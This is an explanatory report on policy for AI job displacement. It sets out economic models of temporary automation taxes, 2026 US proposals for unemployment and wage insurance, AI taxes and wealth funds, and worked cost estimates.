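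The awards are probably too small to stop a company that expects large savings. If the AI system cost almost nothing to run, Zhou's employer would save enough on his old salary to recover 260,000 yuan in less than eleven months and the larger total in under two years. The prospect of paying double severance gives companies a stronger reason to negotiate before they dismiss anyone. Pak (2026) reports in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that workers remain vulnerable despite the rulings, because China's leaders are pushing companies to adopt AI while the economy is weak.

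## Economic models of how fast to automate when workers lose

The Chinese rulings put a price on replacing one person. Economists have used models, which are simplified economies written as equations, to try to work out what such a price should be across a whole economy and how long it should last. They look for the policy that leaves people best off, and in most of the models that policy includes a tax on automation, a substitution fee paid to the government. The models differ on how large the tax should be and whether better compensation would make it unnecessary.

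### A tax that fades as workers move on

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, divide the economy into "islands", each of which is a kind of job or a slice of an industry. When a machine can do the work on some islands, the wage there falls to whatever the machine costs. People leave those islands slowly because finding a new job or learning a new skill takes time. Everyone gains in the long run because wages rise on the other islands, but workers are worse off while they are still competing with the machine.

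Because their wage equals the machine's cost, a tax on the machine raises it. The tax also makes firms use fewer machines than would be efficient, so the best rate balances the two effects. For each year it is

τ = sum over groups of workers of (ℓw / m) × (χ / χ̄ − 1) × e

where ℓw is the group's total wages, m is spending on the machines, χ is the social value of an extra dollar for someone in the group, χ̄ is the average of that value over everyone, and e is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when machine use rises by 1 percent. Once the displaced workers have all moved or retired, the tax is zero.

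Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to the automation of routine American jobs such as clerical and factory work. Workers who held such jobs in 1985 had 16 percent slower income growth by 2007 than similar workers elsewhere. The model reproduces this gap if only 2.7 percent of them moved to other work each year. The best tax on automation started at 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well households could borrow and share risks, and then declined. Without the tax, automation left the displaced workers 1 to 3 percent worse off over their lives and everyone else 8 percent better off. The tax turned the displaced workers' loss into a gain and reduced everyone else's gain by one or two points.

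### A sudden shock in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how the formula behaves. Of every 100 workers, 10 do a job that a machine can suddenly do for 30 percent less than their wage. These workers spend everything they earn and cannot borrow. At Lehr and Restrepo's rates, 4.7 percent of those still in the job leave it each year, 2.7 percent for other work and 2 percent to retire. The government shares the tax revenue equally among all 100 workers. The example also assumes that buyers spend a fixed share of their money on what the 10 workers produce, and that a dollar does four times as much good for someone who consumes half as much.

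With no tax, the 10 workers' wage immediately falls by 30 percent and everyone else's rises by 4 percent. The best first-year tax is 28 percent, which limits the fall to 10 percent and the others' raise to about 1 percent. At that rate, the 10 workers' wages are 9.9 times the spending on machines, an extra dollar does 24 percent more good for them than for the average person, and 1 percent more machines would lower their wage by 0.103 percent. Multiplying 9.9, 0.24 and 0.103 gives about 0.25, and the effect on the other 90 workers adds the remaining 0.03 of the tax rate.

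The last two columns show what happens if taxes and benefits also close part or all of the gap between each person's pay and the average, without making anyone work less.

| Year | Workers still in the job | Best tax, no insurance | Best tax, half the gap closed | Best tax, whole gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 28% | 11% | 0% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 23% | 8% | 0% |
| 20 | 3.9 | 18% | 5% | 0% |
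| 40 | 1.5 | 9% | 2% | 0% |

Insurance that closes half the gap cuts the tax by more than half, because workers need less help and keep only part of any wage increase the tax brings them. With full insurance, the machine's adoption should not be slowed at all. The tax rates are higher than Lehr and Restrepo's because their machines improved over two decades, which gave workers time to leave before the wage fell far.

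So in this model better compensation does justify faster automation, but it is hard to deliver. Lehr and Restrepo agree that payments aimed exactly at the losers would work better than a tax, but governments have trouble identifying those workers. They cite an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of earnings that workers lost to trade. Broader benefits also go to people who earn little for other reasons, and some recipients may work less, whereas a tax on the machine helps only the workers who compete with it. When Lehr and Restrepo added the protection that American taxes and benefits already give, which replaces about 17 percent of lost income, the best tax became smaller and ended sooner, but did not disappear.

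A high tax also gives workers less reason to leave a declining job. When Lehr and Restrepo included this effect in their model, the tax had to be phased out faster, and in some versions the government was subsidizing the machines by 2020.

These results don't justify slowing invention. A small tax reduces output very little and raises revenue to share, whereas a machine that arrives later produces nothing in the meantime. In the routine-jobs case, halving the technology's rate of improvement would have lowered welfare by 0.42 percent, even with no tax in place.

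### Workers who cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's tax depends on a preference for helping people who have less. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar tax without that preference. In their model, displaced workers expect their pay to recover after a slow move to a new occupation, and they want to borrow against that recovery, but lenders refuse.

A firm in their model automates until the last bit of automation breaks even over time. That is, the sum of e^(−rt) × Δ(t) over all years t is zero, where r is the interest rate and Δ(t) is the net gain in output in year t. Gains grow as displaced workers move into jobs where they are more productive, so the early years have the lowest gains. Suppose a project lowers income by $95 this year and raises it by $100 next year. At 5 percent interest, it roughly breaks even. But a displaced worker who is behind on the rent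 might trade $100 next year for $80 now, which would make the project a bad one for her. The firm has no reason to count her need for money now, because it uses the interest rate of people who have savings.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to American wages since 1980. The best tax on automation investment starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Displaced workers gain 0.80 percent, other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent.

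Here too, money could replace the tax if it fully relieved the workers who cannot borrow. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker to help as much as the tax does. That is twice the maximum payment under the American wage insurance program, and many more people would need it. Supplements would compare much better with the tax if a large program paid for itself, as the small American one appears to have done. In an earlier version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) found that slowing automation brought important gains even alongside generous social insurance. They estimated the total gain at 4 percent, compared with 0.20 percent in the published paper, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction.

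The argument is weaker for some of the people AI threatens. Beraja and Zorzi point out that language AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than machine operators or cashiers. A software engineer with savings can cover living expenses while retraining, but a freelance translator may not be able to.

### Income taxes that ignore occupation

Two other models start from the limits of the income tax. A tax office can see that someone earns $45,000, but it cannot easily tell whether she is a skilled worker on short hours or a full-time clerk whose wage a machine has lowered. If it gives more to everyone at that income, some skilled workers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax avoids this problem by narrowing the wage gap before income tax is applied. Costinot and Werning (2022) call this predistribution in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. If the government could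 tax each kind of worker separately, the best robot tax would be zero.

Costinot and Werning's formula for a robot tax requires only an estimate of how robots change wages at each level of income, not a judgment about how much inequality is acceptable. An April 2022 draft gave a tax of 3.78 to 6.42 percent. The later range was 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, even though Werning said they had started with all the ingredients for a big tax. For the same effect on wages, the tax is lower when the technology makes up more of the economy, because taxing something firms use everywhere distorts more production. Costinot and Werning therefore conclude that the tax may have to fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. If AI becomes much more widespread than industrial robots, the tax on AI would be lower unless AI also did much more damage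 to wages.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro 2017, revised 2020) models people who choose between routine and other work when they are young and can never switch. In this model, the best tax on robots is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after. It then drops to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before robots were introduced have retired. Keeping the tax longer would encourage young people to enter routine jobs that will disappear.

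This plan depends on a promise that later governments would want to break. In 2048 there will still be some routine workers who have already chosen their occupations, and a government that cares about them will be tempted to tax robots again. The concern for workers that motivates a temporary tax therefore also makes it hard to convince people that the tax will end. If young people expect it to return, fewer of them will learn other skills.

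### Costs that fall on other firms and other workers

More recent models of AI add costs that the automating firm passes on to others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) assumes that laid-off workers buy less of what their industry sells. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and an AI system can do her job for $15,000, which saves the firm s = $35,000. If she recovers 30 percent of her lost pay and spends half her income on the industry's products, the industry loses ℓ = $17,500 in sales. If N = 10 equal firms share the market, the firm that replaced her loses only $1,750 of those sales.

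Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N) / k of its jobs, where k measures how quickly further automation becomes more difficult. If the firms decided together, they would automate a share (s − ℓ) / k. With k at $50,000, each firm automates 66.5 percent of its jobs when deciding alone, compared with 35 percent when they decide together. All ten firms would earn more at 35 percent, but each gains by automating more, whatever the others do. A tax of ℓ × (1 − 1/N), or $15,750 per automated job, would reduce the share to 35 percent.

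As in the two-worker example, the effect of compensation depends on who pays. A basic income paid to everyone leaves each firm's decision unchanged. If public money from outside the industry replaced all of the worker's lost pay, sales would not fall, and the firms would automate 70 percent of jobs, none of it excessive. If the firm had to pay the same $35,000 as severance, that would cancel the whole saving from automation, and no firm would automate any jobs.

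Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider workers who own rights in the data that trains AI and bargain over those rights through AI agents. They treat any payment the workers win as severance, which reduces excess automation but does not end it unless the payment replaces all the lost spending. The remaining harm falls on rival firms, whose owners are not part of the bargain. The analysis probably overstates the income workers would get from data rights, because it leaves out what the data would sell for. Workers whose recordings are interchangeable, like the customer service agents, would get very little.

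The $15,750 tax is not a reliable guide to policy. Firms in the basic model always produce as much as before but sell it for less, so part of what the owners lose goes to customers as lower prices. The model counts incomes in dollars and leaves out that gain. It also counts money that owners do not spend in this industry as lost, although that money may pay wages in another.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo justify a tax on automation without assuming that sales fall. Firms automate until the last machine barely pays for itself, so the last tasks they automate add little output but still displace people, as in the replacement of worker B. When employment is already too low, society loses more from automating those tasks than the firm gains.

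Displaced workers can also get in one another's way. In Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, AI eventually takes over the same share of work whatever the speed, and only the timing changes. Displaced workers need instructors, training places and counselors, of which there are a limited number. The number who finish retraining in a year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where Z is the system's capacity, U is the number of people waiting or training, and ρ is the rate at which they would finish if there were no queue. When ρU is three times Z, each person finishes at less than a third of the normal rate. Some give up and leave the labor force for disability benefits or early retirement.

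Levy Yeyati compares a transition in which AI goes from 10 to 90 percent of its final use in 14.6 years with one that takes 4.4 years. The faster transition raises the peak rate of displacement from 2.6 percent of the workforce a year to about 8.7 percent, and the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force from 8 to 26 percent. For the faster path to be worth it, AI must raise labor productivity by a further 7.2 percent once it is fully in use, or 12 percent if one gives no value to people's time outside work. At the peak, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years after the peak, the cost falls to 0.46 years, so employers who wait to displace workers do less harm to those already displaced from other firms.

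Faster automation is safer when there is more training capacity. With the most capacity Levy Yeyati considers, the faster path needs a gain of only 3.4 percent. As capacity shrinks, the required gain rises to 9 percent, then falls to 7.6 percent because many workers drop out even on the slow path.

### The assumptions behind the disagreements

A 7 percent tax on a $15,000 AI system is $1,050, while the tax in the layoff model is $15,750. Most of the difference comes from what happens to the money a firm saves. Lehr and Restrepo assume it becomes higher incomes elsewhere, so the only problem is who receives it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume the industry loses much of it in sales. The first assumption is more plausible when AI replaces one occupation, and the second during a wave of layoffs in a recession, when the savings are slow to become anyone's wages.

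The two models also differ on how much slower automation helps workers. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers leave at the same rate however many others are leaving, so slowing the technology does little for them and reduces output. In Levy Yeyati's model, workers leave more slowly when more of them are leaving at once. Cash compensation is least able to replace a slower path in this second case. A displaced accountant who receives full pay for two years still needs a place on a course, and adding instructors takes time even when there is money to hire them.

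In some models, the government compensates workers without changing the pace of automation. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes an economy in which a tax on the workers whom AI helps keeps the wages of the workers it replaces at their old level. Both groups can be better off, and the tax needed rises at first and then falls as AI becomes more productive. This works because the government can tell the two groups apart, which Costinot and Werning assume it cannot do. In *Optimal Taxes and Basic Income during an Episode of Automation*, workers are the majority and set policy in their own interest. They tax capital more heavily than labor in the long run, whatever the technology, and pay the extra revenue to workers. The tax is permanent because it is meant to share income, not to help people through a transition.

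The case for a temporary tax is strongest when displaced workers have other jobs to move into, cannot move quickly and have little to live on in the meantime. The tax rates in the robot studies are a poor guide for software. A tax set as a percentage of the machine's price matters when the machine costs 70 percent as much as the worker. If an AI system does a $40,000 job for $2,000 a year, a 7 percent tax adds $140, which is too little to make any employer wait.

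### What the models leave out

New workers fare well in these models. In Lehr and Restrepo's, every newcomer starts on an island that has not been automated. At their retirement rate of 2 percent a year, an occupation could shrink by a fifth in about 11 years without layoffs if employers stopped hiring. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also argue for gradual change, which lets some workers retire and new ones choose other fields. This helps new workers only if the other fields are hiring, and automating junior work can remove the training that produces senior workers.

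The models almost entirely leave out bargaining power. In most of them, wages depend on what workers produce or what the machine costs, so a worker who becomes replaceable loses only the wage. The longshoremen got their fund in 1960, while they could still stop the ships. A government can promise compensation and then stop paying, as Congress did when it let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse. If workers can enforce such promises only while employers still need them, slower automation is worth more than the models suggest, because it gives workers time to get the money or a contract first. That benefit is lost if they don't use the time to bargain.

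The models also depend on workers having other jobs to move to. In the invented case, the tax fades only because workers leave. If they had nowhere to go and no one retired, the tax would stay at 28 percent forever, and the government would be taxing machines to provide an income it could provide more cheaply in other ways.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) sets out when an industry would stop employing people altogether. If people and machines work well in mixed teams, firms replace people gradually, and some people keep their jobs as long as adding one person to an all-machine firm is worth more than the lowest wage. If mixed teams do worse than all-human or all-machine ones, the industry can switch from full employment to none as soon as machines produce more per dollar. A tax that starts low and rises over a decade, like Beraja and Zorzi's, would come too late for such a sudden switch.

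## Proposals of 2026 to insure workers against AI displacement

How much insurance workers need depends on how many of them AI displaces, and in December 2026 there was still little evidence on that. The American unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in October and had stayed below 5 percent since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI had therefore not caused mass unemployment, though it may already have been putting some groups out of work or keeping them from getting first jobs.

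### Jobs lost so far

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts in those months at 692,510, down 41 percent from the year before. Cuts blamed on AI more than doubled, while cuts for every other reason fell by about half, from roughly 1,116,000 to 550,000. Government agencies, which had cut heavily in 2025, account for about half of that fall. The rise in AI cuts could mean that AI is displacing more people, or that employers now blame AI for cuts they would once have attributed to something else.

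The monthly count also fluctuates sharply. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times the October figure, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same data. A few large announcements can cause such a jump, and some describe plans for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

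Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts for all reasons in 2026, the most of any industry. But in November, many of the employers citing AI were consumer goods makers and insurers. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest monthly total on record.

Layoff counts miss people whom employers never hired. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, cites American studies that found weaker job growth for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service. Layoff counts also miss freelance writers, coders and illustrators who have lost work.

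Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, warned in *Kelly Releases AI for America* that there could be 12 million "job transitions" by 2030. Over five years that is 2.4 million a year, about 15 times the current rate of cuts blamed on AI, although the forecast would include people who change jobs without being laid off. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the numbers does not justify delay. The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance supports that view, because the program took seven years to approve its first workers.

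### Who would get what

Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that it would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's old wage for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $60,000 a year would get about $865 a week, or $22,500 in all. The factory workers in the wage insurance study received about two-fifths of their old pay. The bill would also fund service jobs that lead to careers that depend on human judgment or physical presence. The money would come from an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it out of new taxes on technology companies.

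Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced a broader reform of unemployment insurance in October. His *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028 and replace a minimum share of wages. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. A separate Transition Wages program would give up to 26 more weeks of support to people who lost their jobs to technological change and were retraining. Gig workers and others not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance could claim a jobseeker's allowance.

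Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes letting workers choose an unemployment fund run by a union or similar organization instead of the state's fund. Their payroll contributions would go to the fund they chose, which would pay their benefits, match them with jobs and arrange training. He hopes workers would join unions through the funds and gain a say in how employers introduce AI. Union membership has fallen from about a third of American workers in the mid-twentieth century to about a tenth.

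Hertel-Fernandez's proposal addresses whether workers have the power to enforce a promise of compensation, which the economic models leave out. It would also draw the complaint that union officers could spend the money as they liked, the same complaint that led to the musicians' union losing control of its fund in 1947. The proposal would require the government to certify each organization. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the essay, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against. Opponents have not yet campaigned against it, so support could fall.

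Anthropic ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it recommends wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles, and investment accounts that could eventually cover all working-age adults. At about 10 percent, it recommends longer unemployment benefits, plus payments for people who have used up their benefits and for new job seekers who have looked for work and found none. If unemployment exceeded the highest rate on record, it would consider permanent support such as a universal basic income. Anthropic sells AI, and its proposals would cost the company little until unemployment was very high.

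The table also lists a House bill from Representative Greg Casar of Texas and a Senate bill from Bernie Sanders of Vermont. The bills would raise money from AI companies to fund public jobs and public dividends.

| Proposal | Who qualifies | Benefit and duration | Who pays | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | People who lose jobs through no fault of their own | 75% of old wage for 26 weeks | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess AI profits | Job loss |
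| Wyden | Unemployed and gig workers, with extra help for those displaced by technology | 26 to 52 weeks, plus up to 26 weeks while retraining | Payroll taxes and federal funds, with a separate tax on data centers | Job loss, then 8.5% unemployment |
| Hertel-Fernandez | Workers who choose a certified fund | Unemployment benefits, job matching and training | Employers, workers and federal subsidies | Job loss |
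| Anthropic | Groups that widen as unemployment rises | Temporary at first, possibly permanent later | Government, possibly with taxes on AI use | About 5%, about 10% and record unemployment |
| Casar | People hired into publicly funded jobs | Wages for work such as building homes or caring for children | Tax on large AI companies | Tax rate rises with unemployment |
| Sanders | The whole public | Yearly dividend and public services | One-time tax paid in AI company stock | None |

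None of the four bills was close to passing in early December. Wyden's had three co-sponsors, and Kelly's and Sanders's had none when Roll Call reported on them in September. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### How late an unemployment trigger would come

With an unemployment trigger, officials do not have to decide who lost a job to AI, but a national rate rises slowly. The American labor force is about 170 million people. From a starting rate of 4.1 percent, unemployment would reach 8.5 percent only if about 7.5 million more people were out of work, and 10 percent only if about 10 million more were. If AI put 1.5 million customer service agents, translators and junior programmers out of work and none of them found another job, the national rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

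The unemployment rate also leaves out people who give up looking for work. Anthropic acknowledges this and wants governments to also watch wages, underemployment and labor force participation. State triggers would help in places where one threatened industry dominates, but an occupation spread across all 50 states could collapse without setting off any state's trigger.

Timing matters most for Anthropic's boldest recommendation, its support for government rules to "manage the pace of displacement" if unemployment reaches about 10 percent. It argues that the rules must bind every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. That is a good reason for regulation, and it applies equally at 5 percent unemployment. In Levy Yeyati's model, displaced workers crowd one another out of training, so slowing displacement helps most before a queue for training has formed.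 By the time unemployment reached 10 percent, millions of people would already be in that queue.

### Which taxes employers would feel

Suppose an AI system that costs $5,000 a year can do the work of an employee who earns $60,000. Replacing her saves the employer $55,000 a year. Compensating her from general revenue would not change that saving, as with workers A and B.

A tax on AI companies would reduce the employer's saving only slightly. Casar's tax applies to the value of the tokens (units of text that AI systems process) a company sells or to its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. If the rate were 10 percent and the AI company passed all of it on, the employer would pay another $500 a year and still save $54,500. Kelly's tax on AI use would work in much the same way. His taxes on advertising and excess profits would have even less effect, because neither makes AI much more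 expensive to use. Wyden's data center tax would raise the cost of computing, which is small compared with what the employer saves.

A general tax on AI also falls on uses that help people keep their jobs. A nurse who uses AI to write up her notes would pay the same rate as a company that uses it to close a call center.

Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would help cancel a tax break companies get when they automate a job. Part of that tax break comes from payroll tax. An American employer pays 7.65 percent on most wages, or $4,590 a year on a $60,000 salary, and owes nothing comparable on software. To cancel that difference, a tax on a $5,000 AI system would have to be about 92 percent, and the required rate would rise as AI got cheaper. One advantage of Casar's design for controlling the pace of AI substitution is that the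 tax rises with unemployment, though it would also rise in an ordinary recession that AI did not cause.

None of these bills would charge an employer for each worker it replaces. A fee of $9,000, enough to cover the wage insurance costed below, would take the employer in this example about two months to recover. It would mostly determine who pays for the insurance and would stop only barely profitable replacements. A fee of $100,000, the full loss that workers A and B suffered in the invented case, would take 22 months to recover. It would make many employers hesitate and would noticeably slow substitution.

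The United States already has a weak version of this fee. States charge employers more for unemployment insurance after layoffs but cap the increase, so companies with many layoffs may not bear the full cost, as AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out. Raising the caps would make layoffs more expensive without anyone having to prove what caused them. It would also make employers more cautious about hiring, and a company could still avoid the charge by not replacing people who leave. Wyden's bill would instead have the federal government pay the whole cost of extended benefits. That would protect employers from higher taxes in a slump but leave taxpayers paying for the longest spells of unemployment.

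Anthropic's proposed tax credit for retraining and keeping workers would discourage replacement the same way a fee would. Losing a $9,000 credit for replacing someone would cost an employer as much as paying a $9,000 fee. But taxpayers would also be paying companies to keep workers the companies had never planned to replace.

Private funding is the proposal least likely to affect how fast AI replaces workers. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched RAISE US in 2026 to help workers adjust to AI. It has $500 million, and its partners include Bank of America and Anthropic, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. Its donors choose what to give and owe nothing more when they replace a worker. Raimondo opposes slowing AI development and wants the country to rethink how it trains workers. She has also endorsed Kelly's bill.

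Most of the bills' supporters are concerned with fairness rather than the pace of AI substitution. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, argued in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) that companies bringing in AI should pay to repair the harm it causes. That argument supports taxing those companies even if no employer changes its plans.

### The cost at three scales

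In the Brookings Institution article *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan (2026) presents his insurance plan as one the country can afford. Whether such a plan stays affordable depends on how many people claim it and whether they find work.

A hypothetical program offers the wage insurance that older trade-displaced workers received, but without the age limit or the $10,000 ceiling. Each displaced worker earned $60,000. Three-quarters soon find new jobs at $48,000, and the program pays them half of the $12,000 annual difference for two years, or $12,000 each. The other quarter receive nothing, so the average cost is $9,000 per displaced worker. This estimate leaves out administrative costs and any extra tax revenue from people returning to work sooner.

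The table shows yearly spending after the program has run for two years. The last two columns show how long Kelly's starting money and the RAISE US fund would last if they paid for nothing else.

| Workers displaced per year | Yearly cost | $30 billion lasts | $500 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | $1.2 billion | About 26 years | 5 months |
| 2 million | $18 billion | 20 months | 10 days |
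| 10 million | $90 billion | 4 months | 2 days |

The first row matches the average number of workers Trade Adjustment Assistance covered each year in the mid-2000s, and it is close to the current rate of job cuts blamed on AI. The second is a little below Kelly's forecast. In the third, about 6 percent of the labor force would lose their jobs to AI every year.

The country could afford even $90 billion, which is a little over 1 percent of federal spending. The bigger problem is the assumption that three-quarters of the workers find new jobs. If 10 million people lost their jobs each year, they would compete with one another for openings, and many might accept less than $48,000. If the new jobs paid $36,000, the cost per person who found one would double to $24,000.

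### When there are few jobs to move to

If only 30 percent of the 10 million instead found work at $48,000, the cost of wage insurance would fall to $36 billion, because the program pays only people with jobs. The other 7 million would get nothing from it, so the lower cost would mean that the program was helping far fewer people.

Supporting those 7 million costs much more. Kelly's benefit would pay each of them $22,500 over 26 weeks, a total of $158 billion, and then stop. Another 7 million could be in the same position by the end of the following year.

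Retraining has the same limit. If 100 displaced accountants compete for 40 openings, a course can change which of them get hired, but 60 will still be without a job. Training creates employment only where employers have vacancies they cannot fill for lack of skills. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls skills the most powerful defense against technological disruption, and many of the bills in Congress center on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). This focus makes sense if AI removes some occupations while others grow, but in a broad decline it would prepare people for jobs that were also disappearing.

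Anthropic also concedes that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI can replace people across most of the economy. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, likewise argues that sweeping job losses would call for other policies.

Casar's proposed Work Protection Administration would create jobs by giving grants to states, cities, unions and nonprofits for work such as housing construction and elder care. At $48,000 a job, hiring all 7 million people would cost $336 billion a year in wages alone. The public would get houses and care for the money, but few displaced office workers could start building houses without training, and a government-created job may not restore the standing that came with the old one.

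### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Wyden's Transition Wages would go only to people who had lost their jobs to technological change, so someone would have to decide which job losses it had caused. The Labor Department struggled to make the same judgment about imports, even with evidence from customs records and foreign suppliers. There is less evidence to link a job loss to AI.

Suppose an insurer with 100 claims handlers introduces an AI system that drafts replies to customers. Over two years, 15 handlers retire and the insurer does not replace them. It moves ten others to sales, then merges with a competitor and lays off 15 more. The merged company may need fewer handlers because it has closed duplicate offices, because AI has made the remaining handlers faster, or because a rival with cheaper AI has taken some of its customers. All three probably contributed, and no record shows how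 many of the job losses each one caused.

A test that asks only whether AI contributed to a job loss will exclude almost nobody once nearly every workplace uses AI, and will mainly delay payments. If officials instead require AI to be the main cause, most claims will fail, as early claims under Trade Adjustment Assistance did. A cause test works best when the cause is rare and easy to see, as when a company closes a call center and announces that software will take the calls.

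Employers' accounts will not settle whether AI caused a layoff either. If blaming AI brings a fee, companies will deny that AI was the cause, as New York's layoff notices suggest. If taxpayers pay, blaming AI costs a company nothing and gets its former employees an extra 26 weeks of support. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labor-data firm Lightcast that employers who cite AI should name the work it changes. Requiring this would make false claims harder, but companies could still describe real changes that had little to do with the layoffs.

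Casar's bill has a small version of the problem. When a company runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, there may be no seller to tax. The company would pay instead, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. It could say that it had cut staff for other reasons and used the model to serve customers better.

For these reasons, the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favors a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". Kelly's 75 percent benefit follows this approach, as does most of Wyden's bill. A cause-neutral program would pay some people who did not lose their jobs to AI, but it would reach workers far sooner than an AI-specific one and would not pay two laid-off neighbors different amounts because only one employer mentioned AI.

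### Help for the displaced or for everyone

A program that covers layoffs from any cause still helps only people who have lost work, whereas a universal program would pay everyone or give everyone a share in the wealth that AI produces.

One argument for limiting help to displaced workers is cost. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, about 35 times as much as wage insurance for 10 million displaced workers. Higher taxes would recover much of this from people who kept their jobs, but the government would still have to raise the money. The payment would also replace only a fifth of a lost $60,000 salary, while giving the same amount to wealthy retirees whom AI had made richer.

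*Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution, argues for targeted help on different grounds, because it expects the effects on jobs to be uneven and sweeping programs to miss the people hurt most. Solon and Gramm's *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* goes further, warning that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. That warning applies to benefits that stop when a person takes a job, but it applies poorly to wage insurance, which only people who go back to work receive. Anthropic also cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer unemployment benefits did little to stop people from looking for work. Those benefits were temporary, however, and permanent ones might have a larger effect.

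Some advocates of generous help reject a basic income because they want people to have work. The Democracy Journal article *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* calls for "Universal Economic Dignity, Not Universal Basic Income".

The case for universal benefits is strongest for people whom a job-loss test would miss, such as graduates who can't find work. They have lost nothing that an insurer could measure, but a universal payment would reach them without a claim. Wyden's jobseeker's allowance, Kelly's service jobs and Anthropic's payments to newcomers would also reach some of them, but each has conditions that someone would have to enforce.

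Sanders makes a separate argument based on ownership. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes AI as a public resource whose value comes from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, and says the public should therefore share in the wealth. On this view, everyone whose words helped train the models has a claim, whether or not they lose a job. Critics can reply that every business draws on public knowledge, and that the AI companies added the research and the computers. This objection is stronger against taking a half stake in the companies than against taking a smaller one.

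The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes a tax that would take stock worth half the value of each company with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales. The stock would go into a fund that pays out 5 percent of its value each year. If the companies were worth $4 trillion and the tax did not reduce that value, the fund would hold $2 trillion and pay out $100 billion a year. Divided equally, that is about $377 for each adult. Spent on wage insurance, it would cover all 10 million displaced workers in the earlier example and leave $10 billion.

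Public ownership looks better the more successful AI becomes. If the companies grew to ten times that value, the yearly payment would be about $3,770, with no new tax. But the government would profit when AI replaced workers, much as Warner now earns more when people make AI music. Sanders would give the government voting shares, which it could use to slow substitution, but that would reduce its dividend.

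Ownership also takes time to build. A $1,000 deposit that grows by 6 percent a year is worth about $3,200 after 20 years but only $1,190 after three, so a 50-year-old whose job disappears in 2029 would get little from an account opened in 2026. Anthropic concedes that its proposed accounts would not cushion displacement in the near term, and recommends starting them early because they need years to grow.

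The two kinds of help could come in sequence. Paying people in proportion to their old wages makes sense for a year or two, while they still have a mortgage based on that salary and some prospect of earning it again. Anthropic argues that if displacement lasts for years, benefits should move toward a common floor. Paying a former engineer three times as much as a former cashier for a decade is hard to justify if neither can find work. The engineer's old salary is by then a poor guide to what she needs, and a new entrant to the labor market who never had a salary has as good a claim as either of them.
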